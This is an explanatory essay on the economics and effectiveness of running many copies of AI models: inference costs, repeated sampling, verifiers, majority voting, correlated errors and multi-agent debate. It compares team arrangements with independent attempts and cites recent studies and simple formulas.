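A person charges about eight times as much for eight hours of work as for one. The models' hourly rates rise steeply as they approach their limits, because they use ever more tokens for each small gain in task length. They also fail about half of these tasks, so each finished task costs about twice as much as each attempt. Ord finds that models capable of longer tasks tend to have higher hourly rates, even on the tasks that suit them best. If this continues, new abilities may appear in tests well before they are worth paying for.

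Ord regards this as moderate evidence. He notes that the chart covers only a small selection of models, and that METR's prices for the OpenAI models were estimates that may be several times too high.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that Ord compared only models that were the best available when they came out, so the comparison misses how quickly each ability gets cheaper afterwards. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, took 43 million tokens with one OpenAI model in April 2025. In December a newer model needed 5 million. Each token cost more, but the total cost fell by about two-thirds. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of a given ability falls five- to tenfold per year. It warns that cheap models trained to imitate larger ones can be brittle and tend to do better on benchmarks than in other uses.

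Ord's rising rates and Epoch AI's falling ones are compatible because Ord looks at the newest models near the limits of their ability, while Epoch AI tracks how the price of one ability falls as later models come out. At Epoch AI's rate, work that costs $120 an hour would cost between $12 and $24 a year later. Hanson's argument requires only competent copies of an existing worker, which could be run after the price falls. But someone who wants a thousand copies of the best model to work on a problem that no model has solved has to pay the initial price.

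### For whom copies are scarce

The number of copies that could run at once depends heavily on the model being copied. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion agents worldwide, assuming they run on cheap models. The number for a single company is harder to estimate, because leading developers do not publish the size of their models and use many of their chips for training and research. The earlier calculation suggests that one gigawatt could run about 31 million copies of a model like DeepSeek V4 Pro. Amodei's "millions of instances" is therefore plausible for a company with a large data center, although his instances also run at 10 to 100 times human speed, and faster copies would each need more hardware.

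As of November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts growth in the capacity for running agents at 4.6-fold in a year. NVIDIA says its next system, Vera Rubin, can produce up to 30 times as much output per megawatt as the GB300 at high speed, though outside reviewers have not yet checked the company's measurement. But demand may be growing faster than supply. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that token use was growing about tenfold per year and predicted a "compute crunch", in which large models become more expensive and most people use smaller ones. Anthropic had already reduced some customers' quotas at peak hours.

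People who can accept somewhat less capable models should have plenty of copies. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* finds that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card are at most about a year behind the leading ones. A student can run one at home for the price of the card and the electricity. Copies remain scarce for a company that needs the newest model to work on long projects, and they would be scarcer still for anyone hoping to run uploads.

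Digital minds come closer to doing without sleep than without food or space, although language models still have to clear their working memory from time to time. They need a small amount of electricity instead of food, and chips instead of living space. Chips are now the largest part of a copy's cost. A company that uses copies as AI researchers also has to divide its chips between running the copies and running the experiments they propose.

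## Independent copies: repeated attempts, voting and shared errors

The simplest way to use copies is to give many of them the same problem and let each work on it alone. Researchers call this repeated sampling. Copies of a language model can reach different answers because the model picks each token partly at random from the likely ones. Without this randomness, a thousand copies would all write essentially the same answer. To join the copies, repeated sampling needs only a way to choose among their results.

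### The chance that at least one copy succeeds

Suppose that one copy solves a problem with probability *p*. It fails with probability 1 − *p*, and if the attempts are independent, *k* copies all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each copy's chance of success, *p*, is 0.02 and 100 copies try independently, the chance that all of them fail is 0.98^100, or about 13%. At least one therefore succeeds about 87% of the time.

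| Chance that one copy succeeds | With 100 copies | With 10,000 copies | With 1,000,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 87% | Nearly certain | Nearly certain |
| 0.1% | 10% | Nearly certain | Nearly certain |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 10% | Nearly certain |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When *p* is small, it takes about 3/*p* copies to have a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. A mind that needs a day for each attempt and succeeds once in 3,000 attempts would probably work for years before it solved the problem. Nine thousand copies would probably solve it within a day, so by the definition used here they have a new ability.

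The bottom row shows the skeptics' case, in which every copy lacks something the problem requires. A very small *p* can be just as bad in practice. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) gives the example of a ten-step problem where the model gets each step right half the time. On average, one attempt in 1,024 succeeds, and 709 attempts give an even chance of a solution. If the problem had forty such steps, an even chance would take about 760 billion attempts.

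### What repeated attempts have achieved

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues had language models attempt each problem up to 10,000 times and measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software faults, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the faults with one attempt at each and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system, which used stronger models, solved 43%. Five attempts by the DeepSeek model also solved more faults than one attempt by GPT-4o, for less than a third of the price.

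If the model had had the same 15.9% chance of solving each fault on every attempt, 20 attempts would have been enough to solve nearly all of them. Coverage rose much more slowly because some faults were easy for the model and others almost impossible. An average score therefore can't be put directly into the formula. A model that averages 2% might have a 4% chance on half the problems and no chance on the rest, in which case no number of copies would solve more than half of them.

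Brown and colleagues gave eight small models from the Pythia family 10,000 attempts at each of a set of competitive programming problems. The models solved none of them, perhaps because they had seen too little code in training. On mathematics problems, one of the smallest Pythia models solved 0.27% with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. Some of that rise may be luck, since 10,000 answers to one question can include the right number by accident.

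Epoch AI ran GPT-5 32 times on FrontierMath, a math benchmark whose answers are usually too complicated to guess. The share of problems solved at least once rose from 29% with one run to 46% with 32, but the gains shrank. Going from one run to two added 5.4 percentage points, while going from 16 to 32 added only 1.5. It then ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each of ten problems that no run had solved, and GPT-5 solved none of them. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 would stay below 50% no matter how many times it tried.

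The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that a later model scored 87% on the same tiers of the benchmark. The comparison with GPT-5 is rough because, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a revision in June 2026 dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. Some of GPT-5's correct answers may have been marked wrong because of errors in the answer key. Still, a gap this large suggests that a better model achieved more than extra copies of GPT-5 could have.

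Better models also seem to make better use of extra attempts and longer runs. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave up to 12 models much larger compute budgets than usual on seven benchmarks, and the newer models usually solved harder tasks with the extra compute. Splitting a fixed budget among parallel attempts worked best on self-contained questions and worst on tasks where the model builds up its work step by step on a computer, probably because each new copy has to start from the beginning.

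### Extra attempts compared with extra training

Comparing repeated attempts with training makes it easier to judge whether many attempts can solve problems that are truly beyond a single copy. Developers often improve a model by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to right answers. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after this training. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the untrained ones caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, an untrained model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version.

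Yue and colleagues conclude that the training made models more likely to find solutions they could already find, but narrowed the range of problems they could solve. To check for lucky guesses, they examined 25 school-level problems that the untrained model rarely solved, and found at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of them. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for 29 problems that a small model got right only after training. The untrained model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) matched the trained models' single-answer results without training, by repeatedly rewriting parts of an answer and favoring versions to which the untrained model assigned high probability.

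In other experiments, training enabled models to solve problems that repeated attempts had not. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a family of programming puzzles that a small model never solved in 128 attempts each. After training in stages, it solved them all. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that training extended what models could solve on logic puzzles, which they had probably seen less of before. On competition mathematics, the result depended on model size. So copies can often substitute for training when a model already has the pieces of a solution but seldom puts them together, though they are much less useful when it has yet to learn the method.

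### Picking out the right answer

Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one attempt gives a right answer, which is only useful if someone can identify that answer. When Brown and colleagues gave the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct a set of mathematics problems, coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. They then tried to choose one answer per problem, by taking a vote or by using a second network trained to score answers. At best, the share of problems with a right answer chosen rose from 40.5% to 41.4% over the same range, even though the model had produced a right answer to almost every problem.

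A verifier closes this gap if it is accurate enough. A proof checker accepts almost no wrong proofs, so mathematicians can run thousands of attempts at an open problem and read only the proofs that pass. Software tests are less strict. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 is right, and a test passes every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. Ten thousand copies would produce 10 right answers and about 100 wrong ones that pass. A passing answer picked at random would be right about 9% of the time, even with a million copies.

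Real tests can accept wrong solutions and reject correct ones. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results when run repeatedly on the same solution. In a set of 122 programming contest problems, the tests for 35 rejected solutions listed as correct.

A copy can also use a verifier to decide whether to keep looking for an answer. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit multiple answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many fields. Resubmission raised the models' scores by 25.2 percentage points when they received feedback from a grader on whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when they did not. Even the smaller gain relies on lenient scoring, which counts a question as solved if any of the submitted answers was right.

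When there is no outside test, one copy can judge the work of others. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, and a small pilot by McFadyen and colleagues suggests that a model choosing among answers can recover much of the lost score on some benchmarks. But the judge may make the same mistakes as the copies it is judging. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was larger for models from the judge's own company or family, so having copies grade one another is especially risky.

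### Voting

Copies that have no verifier to check their answers can vote on them. The classic argument for voting is the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an 18th-century French mathematician. Suppose that voters choose independently between two answers and each is right 60% of the time. The majority of three voters is then right about 65% of the time, because all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216 and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is right 75% of the time with eleven voters and 98% with 101. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, adding voters makes the majority less accurate, and the majority of 101 voters is right only 2% of the time.

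When a question has many possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. If 30% of the copies find the right answer and the others scatter over dozens of wrong ones, the vote succeeds. But once there are enough copies, the vote almost always picks the model's most common answer, and adding more doesn't make that answer any more likely to be right. This explains why the voting scores of Brown and colleagues leveled off at around 100 attempts while coverage kept rising.

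Voting among a small number of copies still gives a useful improvement in accuracy. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reanalyzes results for 14 combinations of models and tests. One run was right 67.0% of the time on average, and a vote among five runs was right 74.7% of the time. Five voters with independent errors, each right 67% of the time, would have reached about 80%.

The jury theorem assumes that one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Copies of a language model have the same weights, so they tend to find the same questions hard, and their mistakes can be correlated even though none of them sees the others' answers and each makes its own random choices. For example, if every copy has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half of a test's two-answer questions and a 10% chance on the other half, one copy scores 50% on average. A majority vote among a thousand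 copies also scores 50%, because it gets nearly every question in the first half right and nearly every question in the second half wrong.

### The effective number of copies

The correlation between copies, written ρ, measures how strongly they tend to succeed or fail together. It is 0 if one copy's result gives no information about another's and 1 if the copies are always right or wrong together. In the example just given, ρ is 0.64.

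To see how correlation reduces the value of a group, score each copy's answer as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let σ² be the variance of one score. The sum of *N* scores has variance *N*σ² from the copies themselves, plus ρσ² for each of the *N*(*N* − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by *N*² gives the variance of the average:

σ² × (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) / *N*.

The average of *M* independent scores has variance σ²/*M*. Setting the two equal and solving for *M* gives the effective number of copies:

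*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ).

With 30 copies and a correlation of 0.5, this is 30/15.5, or about 1.9 independent minds. As *N* grows, the result approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation no number of copies is equivalent to more than 2 independent minds.

| Correlation between copies | 30 copies are worth | 1,000 copies are worth | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 1,000 | None |
| 0.1 | 7.7 | 9.9 | 10 |
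| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.03 |

The higher correlations in the table are realistic for at least one small model. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) measured how much copies of Qwen2.5-7B agreed before exchanging any messages. On the table's scale, agreement was about 0.97 on difficult multiple-choice questions and 0.51 on mathematics problems with numerical answers. These figures include agreement on right answers, so they overstate how often the copies shared an error.

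The formula also applies only to averages and, approximately, to votes. If a verifier can recognize success, only one copy has to be right. The 250 attempts on SWE-bench Lite more than tripled the number of solved faults, even though every attempt came from a copy of the same model.

### How similar the answers are

Many tasks have no single right answer, and on these a thousand copies might all have the same idea. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a metaphor. They converted each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning and scored how similar the lists were, with 1 as the highest score. In 79% of cases, one model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Randomly paired responses to different requests scored between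 0.1 and 0.2.

Different models also resembled one another, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models independently wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page. When Jiang and colleagues asked for a metaphor about time, most responses compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to unrelated requests are a poor basis for comparison. Two metaphors about time share a subject, a length and a style, even if one compares time to a river and the other to a thief. When two responses to the same request expressed different ideas, their similarity was typically 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the criticism doesn't explain the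 whole effect.

There is still no comparison with people, who have likened time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of them. They don't dispute that the models favor one idea. The river appeared in 80.5% of the metaphors they collected from 15 newer models and in 90.2% of a set from the original study. Someone who asked for a hundred metaphors would therefore get some variety, but far fewer than a hundred different ideas.

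Shared errors are easier to measure on questions with known answers. Kim and colleagues analyzed 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected from random choice among the wrong answers. In a second collection, with 349 models, two models' wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with an expected 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

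The questions may explain part of this overlap. A well-written multiple-choice question has a tempting wrong answer that would catch many people too. The best models also miss mainly the trickiest questions and those with a mistake in the answer key, on which good models would naturally agree. Random choice is therefore a low standard of comparison, as unrelated requests were for the metaphors. But the reason for the shared errors hardly matters in a vote, because the shared wrong answer gets the votes either way. If separately built models share this many errors, copies of one model probably share more.

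### Varying the copies on purpose

Copies don't have to be identical. Besides specializing them in the ways described earlier, an owner could make the copies' choices more random, or start copies of an upload from snapshots taken at different ages. This variety might help a search. Suppose that half of a set of problems can be solved only with one approach and half only with another, and that a copy using the right approach succeeds 2% of the time. If 100 copies all use the first approach, they solve 87% of the first half and none of the second, or about 43% overall. If 50 copies use each approach, they solve 64% of each half, and so 64% overall.

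The easiest change is to add randomness. Jiang and colleagues tried a method called min-p, which lets a model choose less likely words while filtering out the least plausible ones, and doubled the usual randomness setting. Some of the most extreme repetition disappeared, but 61% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that human ratings collected by min-p's own developers show no gain in diversity, so its failure is weak evidence about other methods. In mathematics, *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* found that more randomness helped a trained model explore more widely. Too much randomness makes the text incoherent.

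Assigned personas have had mixed results. In one study, a poet persona had a clearer effect on the variety of models' wording than on the variety of their ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors on twelve topics, using a plain request and five alternatives, one of which told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. This prompt nearly tripled one measure of how widely the responses were spread. The most common idea fell from 48% of the responses that could be classified to about 35%, but the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance.

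Changing a model's internal state is a more drastic option. Zhou, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Hard or Just Unreached?*, took mathematics problems that small open models had failed in six ordinary attempts. They ran each model six more times with the randomness off, and in five of those runs overwrote one of its internal signals, for example with zeros or random numbers. Together, the six runs solved between 10% and 23% of the missed problems, while the one unaltered run solved at most 6%. Six more ordinary attempts would presumably have solved some of these problems too, so altering the signals explains only part of the gain.

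Mixing different models gives up exact copying but might bring in different knowledge. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that, of the arrangements they tested, only mixed teams lowered the correlation enough to get past the ceiling it imposes. The benefit was modest on FrontierMath, where Epoch AI pooled more than 120 runs of many models and found that together they had solved 57% of the problems, compared with 46% for GPT-5 alone. The 32 runs of GPT-5 contributed only one solution that no other run had found. ChatGPT Agent contributed the most, with 14 problems that nothing else solved, and it was the only system with a web search tool. This single case suggests that giving copies access to different information may help more than telling them to think differently.

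Useful variety among copies can be wasted if they don't share their work. Naskręcki's *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem* describes eleven independent attempts at a problem whose solution takes seven steps. Together, the attempts worked out most of the steps, but only one reached the right answer, and none of the copies could use a step that another had found.

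## Whether copies do better when they communicate

In Naskręcki's eleven attempts at one mathematics problem, no copy could use a step that another had found. Letting copies read one another's work could address this, and researchers have tried it in many forms, mostly with teams of two to thirty. Some teams did much better than a single run. It is harder to tell whether teams do better than copies that don't communicate but use the same total amount of computing, and in most comparisons so far they have not.

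### How the teams work

Most of the experiments use one of these arrangements:

- In a debate, every copy first answers alone. The copies then read one another's answers and revise their own, usually for two or three rounds, and vote at the end.
- In a mixture-of-agents, several copies propose answers, and a second layer of copies reads all the proposals and writes improved versions. After a few layers, one last copy merges them. Each layer sees only the layer before it, so the text to be read doesn't keep growing.
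- A coordinator divides the task among workers and combines their results, as in Moonshot's Agent Swarm.
- In a pipeline, copies take turns at different stages. One might solve the problem and the next test the solution, sending it back if it fails.

One model can fill every position in any of these teams, with different instructions for each, but the instructions may help less than intended. In a test described in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026), team members told to act as experts in the relevant field scored 53.4%, while members told only that they were assistants scored 54.4%. The paper concludes that the team's advantage came from repeated attempts, not expertise.

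### The cost of a conversation

A team does more computing than one copy, which makes a simple comparison between them misleading. Suppose five copies debate for three rounds. They write 15 answers, and in the last two rounds each copy also reads four answers by the others. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi works out how many independent attempts the same tokens would buy. With *K* copies and *T* rounds, the number is

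*KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*,

where *r* is the answer's share of the tokens in one attempt and the question makes up the rest. If questions and answers are equally long, *r* is 1/2 and the debate costs as much as 35 attempts. The second term grows roughly with the square of the team's size, so thirty copies debating for three rounds would cost as much as 960 attempts.

A fair test would therefore compare the five debaters with a vote among 35 silent copies, but many published comparisons use a single run instead. Choi, Zhu and Li tested both voting and debate on the 14 combinations of models and tests mentioned earlier. Debate among five copies raised accuracy from the single run's 67.0% to 71.5%, while a vote among five copies raised it to 74.7%. The vote used only the answers the debaters had written before they read anyone else's, so skipping the debate would have used less computation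 and been about three points more accurate.

### Why talking adds no information

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also proves that copies with the same evidence cannot create new information about the answer by talking. Call the answer *Y*, the shared evidence *X* and the transcript of the conversation *H*. Each message depends only on *X*, earlier messages, and random choices unrelated to *Y*, so the transcript is *X* reworked with some noise added. The data processing inequality, a theorem, states that reworking data cannot add information about anything outside it. Therefore I(*Y*; *H* | *X*) = 0, which means that an ideal reasoner who knows *X* learns nothing more about *Y* from *H*. For example, if the only evidence is a blood test that fits two diseases equally well, five copies of a doctor cannot find out which one the patient has by discussing it.

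Real copies are not ideal reasoners, so extra thinking can still help them. The number 8,633 determines its prime factors, but a copy has to do some work to find that they are 89 and 97. Discussion is one way to do such work, since one copy may notice another's arithmetic slip. The theorem implies only that when copies share the same evidence, any gain must come from extra thinking. Voting or a longer chain of reasoning can also supply that thinking, so only experiments can show which method makes the best use of the computing power.

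*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) applies the same inequality to messages between agents. A message is usually a shortened version of what its sender worked out, so the receiver knows less than a single agent that has done all the work. With the number of thinking tokens held constant, single agents consistently matched or beat teams on questions that require finding several facts in sequence, such as where the director of a certain film was born.

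The teams performed about as well as single agents. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculated that the teams were behind by an average of 0.7 percentage points over 96 comparisons and ahead in 32 of them. Half of the comparisons treat one agent refining its own work as a team. Without those, the teams lead by 0.2 points.

### An audit of nine studies

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi collected results for 516 team configurations from nine studies, including those of Tran and Kiela and of Choi, Zhu and Li. On average, the teams' accuracy was 4.2 percentage points lower than that of single agents given repeated attempts or a matched budget. The teams did no better than the single agents in 74% of the comparisons. Five of the studies also reported single runs. Teams beat the single run in 123 cases, but in 53 of these they no longer did better once the single agent could make several attempts and vote.

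The average is a poor guide to teams in general, because six of the nine studies were designed as skeptical audits of claims about teams, and one study supplied 180 of the 516 configurations. When researchers matched a particular resource, such as thinking tokens, the teams were only 1.2 points behind. The evidence is good enough to reject the idea that conversation reliably helps, but particular teams may still do well.

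The paper adds an experiment with copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. On 250 difficult multiple-choice questions, five copies that debated for three rounds scored 56.7%, while voting with the same amount of compute scored 58.1%. The margin of error is about five points, so this is a tie. A mixture-of-agents scored 7.2 points lower than voting, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. The debaters also agreed unanimously on a wrong answer to 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent copies, so someone who treats agreement as a sign of reliability would be misled far more often after a debate than before it.

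A simple model in the same paper helps explain how a debate can lower accuracy. In each round, suppose a wrong copy becomes right with probability *a* and a right copy becomes wrong with probability *b*. If a share *p* of the copies is right, that share changes by

(1 − *p*)*a* − *pb*,

which is zero when *p* = *a*/(*a* + *b*). With *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.1, this happens at 67%. Copies that start out 50% right gain five points in the first round, and copies that start out 80% right lose four. Both groups drift toward 67%, so the same conversation that helps weak copies harms strong ones. The model assumes that *a* and *b* stay fixed no matter how many of the others are right, which is a considerable simplification.

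### What a debating copy is worth

Bertalanič and Fortuna measured how much variety survives when copies talk. They named their study after Maximilien Ringelmann, who reported in 1913 that people working together each contribute less than they would alone. Their law starts from the formula for the effective number of copies but lets the correlation between copies fall as the team grows, from *c* towards zero at a rate set by an exponent β. A team of *N* copies is then worth

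*N* / (1 + *c*(*N* − 1)*N*^−β).

If β is 0, the correlation doesn't fall as the team grows, and the team is never worth more than 1/*c* copies. If β is between 0 and 1, the team's worth keeps growing, but more and more slowly. It grows in proportion to the team's size only if β is at least 1. With *c* and β estimated from teams of two, three and five copies, the law predicted the worth of teams of up to thirty with an average error of 5.5% for the main model tested.

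Worth here means variety of answers. Thirty copies that all give the same answer count as one, and thirty that split evenly between two answers count as two. Bertalanič and Fortuna compared three kinds of revision to separate the effect of other copies' ideas from the effect of trying again. In debate, each copy read the others' real answers. In self-correction, each copy read its own earlier answer instead. In the placebo condition, each copy read answers to unrelated questions, matched in length to the real messages. The table gives the worth of thirty copies of Qwen2.5-7B, calculated from the fitted values of *c* and β.

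| | Hard multiple-choice questions | Mathematics word problems | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers, before any revision | 1.1 | 4.7 | 1.2 |
| After debate | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| After self-correction | 1.2 | 5.8 | 1.3 |
| After placebo messages | 1.5 | 6.3 | 1.8 |

Thirty debating copies were therefore equivalent to between one and two independent copies. Debate contributed little to this on the multiple-choice and science questions, because the copies agreed almost completely before it began. On the mathematics problems, debate removed most of the initial variety. The amount of exposure to peers seemed to matter more than its form, because reading two peers for three rounds produced about as much agreement as reading one peer for six.

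Losing variety would not matter if the copies were converging on the truth, so accuracy matters too. On the mathematics problems, accuracy rose from about 10% to 26% with debate and to 28% with self-correction, in which each copy reread its own work instead of the others'. Individual debaters improved, since more of them switched from wrong to right than the reverse, but their answers also became more alike, which made the final vote less useful. On all three tests, team accuracy after debate was within five percentage points of team accuracy after self-correction.

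Bertalanič and Fortuna mainly tested small open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on questions that included all the necessary information. The larger models they tried had even lower ceilings. Five debating copies of Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before it answers, were worth 1.02. But that model was right 87% of the time alone, so most of this agreement was probably on correct answers. The study gives good reason to doubt that debate makes small models much better at exam questions, but it is weaker evidence about today's leading models on work that takes days.

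### Results in favor of teams

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* that conversation did help when the arrangements they compared used similar amounts of computing. They ran copies of Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from the multiple-choice test used in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment. A single run scored 64.3%. With up to about 20 times as much computing, voting reached 68.7%, debate 70.0% and mixture-of-agents 71.4%.

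Each score has a margin of error of about three points, so neither lead is convincing by itself, and Wunderlich and colleagues rely on the pattern across many configurations. Voting stopped improving at around ten copies, while mixture-of-agents was still improving at the largest size they tried, five copies in four layers. All the arrangements of the 8-billion-parameter version scored below 53%, less than a single run of the larger model, even when they used more computing than that run.

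It is unclear why mixture-of-agents did best here but badly in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment. The larger model may be better at merging proposals. The two experiments also measure computation differently. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi counts every token that a copy reads or writes, whereas Wunderlich and colleagues estimate running time. Computers read text much faster than they write it, and copies in a conversation read a great deal, so measuring by time favors them. Running time is probably also closer to what an owner of the hardware would care about.

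Examination questions may be a poor test of teamwork because they leave little work to divide. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) used six sets of tasks in which agents work with tools over many steps. They compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 configurations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the table, "separate copies" work alone and have their results combined at the end. The last column gives the change relative to the single agent's score.

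| Task | Single agent | Best team | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | Coordinator: 63.1% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | Debate: 34.7% | +9.2% |
| Office work | 62.9% | Debate: 66.4% | +5.6% |
| Tasks in a computer terminal | 34.4% | Separate copies: 35.0% | +1.7% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | Coordinator plus messages between workers: 51.1% | −2.1% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | Coordinator plus messages between workers: 34.6% | −39.1% |

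The worst result came from separate copies on the planning tasks, which scored 70.0% below the single agent. Across all tasks and teams, the average score was 0.3% below the single agent's.

The agents' recorded actions explain much of the spread. To make a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one copy to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which all the copies could already see, so only the third copy did useful work. In financial analysis, one copy could study regulatory news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. A single agent had to do these in turn and covered each thinly.

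The financial result is the best evidence here that teams of copies can do much better than one, but communication accounts for the smaller part of the gain. Copies that never exchanged messages still scored about 57% higher than the single agent. Extra computing may also have contributed to the gain. Kim, Gu and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same limit on total steps, but teams with a coordinator achieved only about a third as many successes per token as single agents did.

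The study also found that teams seldom helped once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. This fits the simple model of debate, in which strong copies have more to lose. In 94% of cases on the terminal and software tasks, the rule correctly predicted whether a team would help. Office work was an exception, as debate helped a little even though single agents already solved 63% of the tasks. The published version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), describes the threshold as a practical rule for choosing an arrangement, not a universal principle.

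None of these teams had more than nine members, and the number of turns per task rose faster than team size. A single agent took about seven turns, while the curve that Kim, Gu and colleagues fitted to their data gives 69 for a team of six and 157 for a team of ten. On a fixed budget, this extra communication leaves each member of a larger team less for its own thinking. The models, which include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also more than a year old. Later ones may coordinate better, though Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reported in the middle of that year that two models coding together still did worse than one alone.

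Pipelines have had modest success. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Sander, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 89 tasks in a computer terminal. With GPT-5-mini, one agent solved 29.6% of the tasks per run, three agents solved 34.1%, five solved 34.8% and seven solved 31.5%. The largest team often ran out of time. With the weaker GPT-5-nano, every arrangement solved about 10%.

The five-agent pipeline wrote about 2.4 times as much text as the single agent, and running the single agent again might have been a better use of the computing. In three runs, the single agent solved 38 of the 89 tasks (43%) at least once, though using this would require some way to recognize the successful runs. The pipeline's own tester was not very good at telling success from failure. In the three-agent version, it sent work back in only 28% of the runs, although about two-thirds of the runs failed.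 Sander and colleagues suspect that later agents tend to accept an earlier agent's reading of the task, and they recommend telling testers to look for faults.

### When communication pays

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi suggests that a team that communicates can outperform independent copies when it mixes models that make different mistakes, when its members hold different evidence, or when an outside test filters their changes. By Tran and Kiela's argument, communication may also help when a task is too long for one agent to keep track of properly. So far, each of these conditions has only partial experimental support.

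In Bertalanič and Fortuna's tests, only mixing three small models in equal numbers raised the ceiling on what a debating team could be worth. The ceiling rose from 1.8 to 2.9 on the mathematics problems and from 1.2 to about 1.8 or 1.9 on the other tests, which is still low. More variety doesn't guarantee better answers. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment, adding a second model made the errors less alike but improved the vote by only 0.3 points. On web research, Kim, Gu and colleagues found that mixed teams with a coordinator scored 12.6 points below teams made up entirely of the stronger model.

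*MoCo* (2026) is more encouraging. It reports that groups of different models solved some problems that none of them had solved alone, although one model might have solved some of those problems on a second attempt.

In principle, communication helps much more when copies have different evidence. Suppose there are three switches, each of three copies knows whether a different one is on, and the question is whether an odd number are on. Neither one copy's knowledge nor any two copies' combined knowledge helps answer it. A vote among any number of silent copies would be no better than a coin toss, but the copies can find the answer by exchanging three short messages. Copies of one model have different evidence only if someone gives them different documents or tools, or if they have had different experiences.

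Copies also have to mention what they know. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi had five copies of Llama 3.1 8B choose among four candidates. The facts that all five could see favored the wrong candidate, and the facts that favored the right one were split among them. A single copy that saw every fact chose correctly 92.5% of the time. When the five copies debated, they chose correctly 18.2% of the time, which was far better than the 1.0% for a vote using nearly the same amount of compute but worse than the 25% expected from random guessing. In 94% of cases, at least one copy left out a fact that only it had seen.

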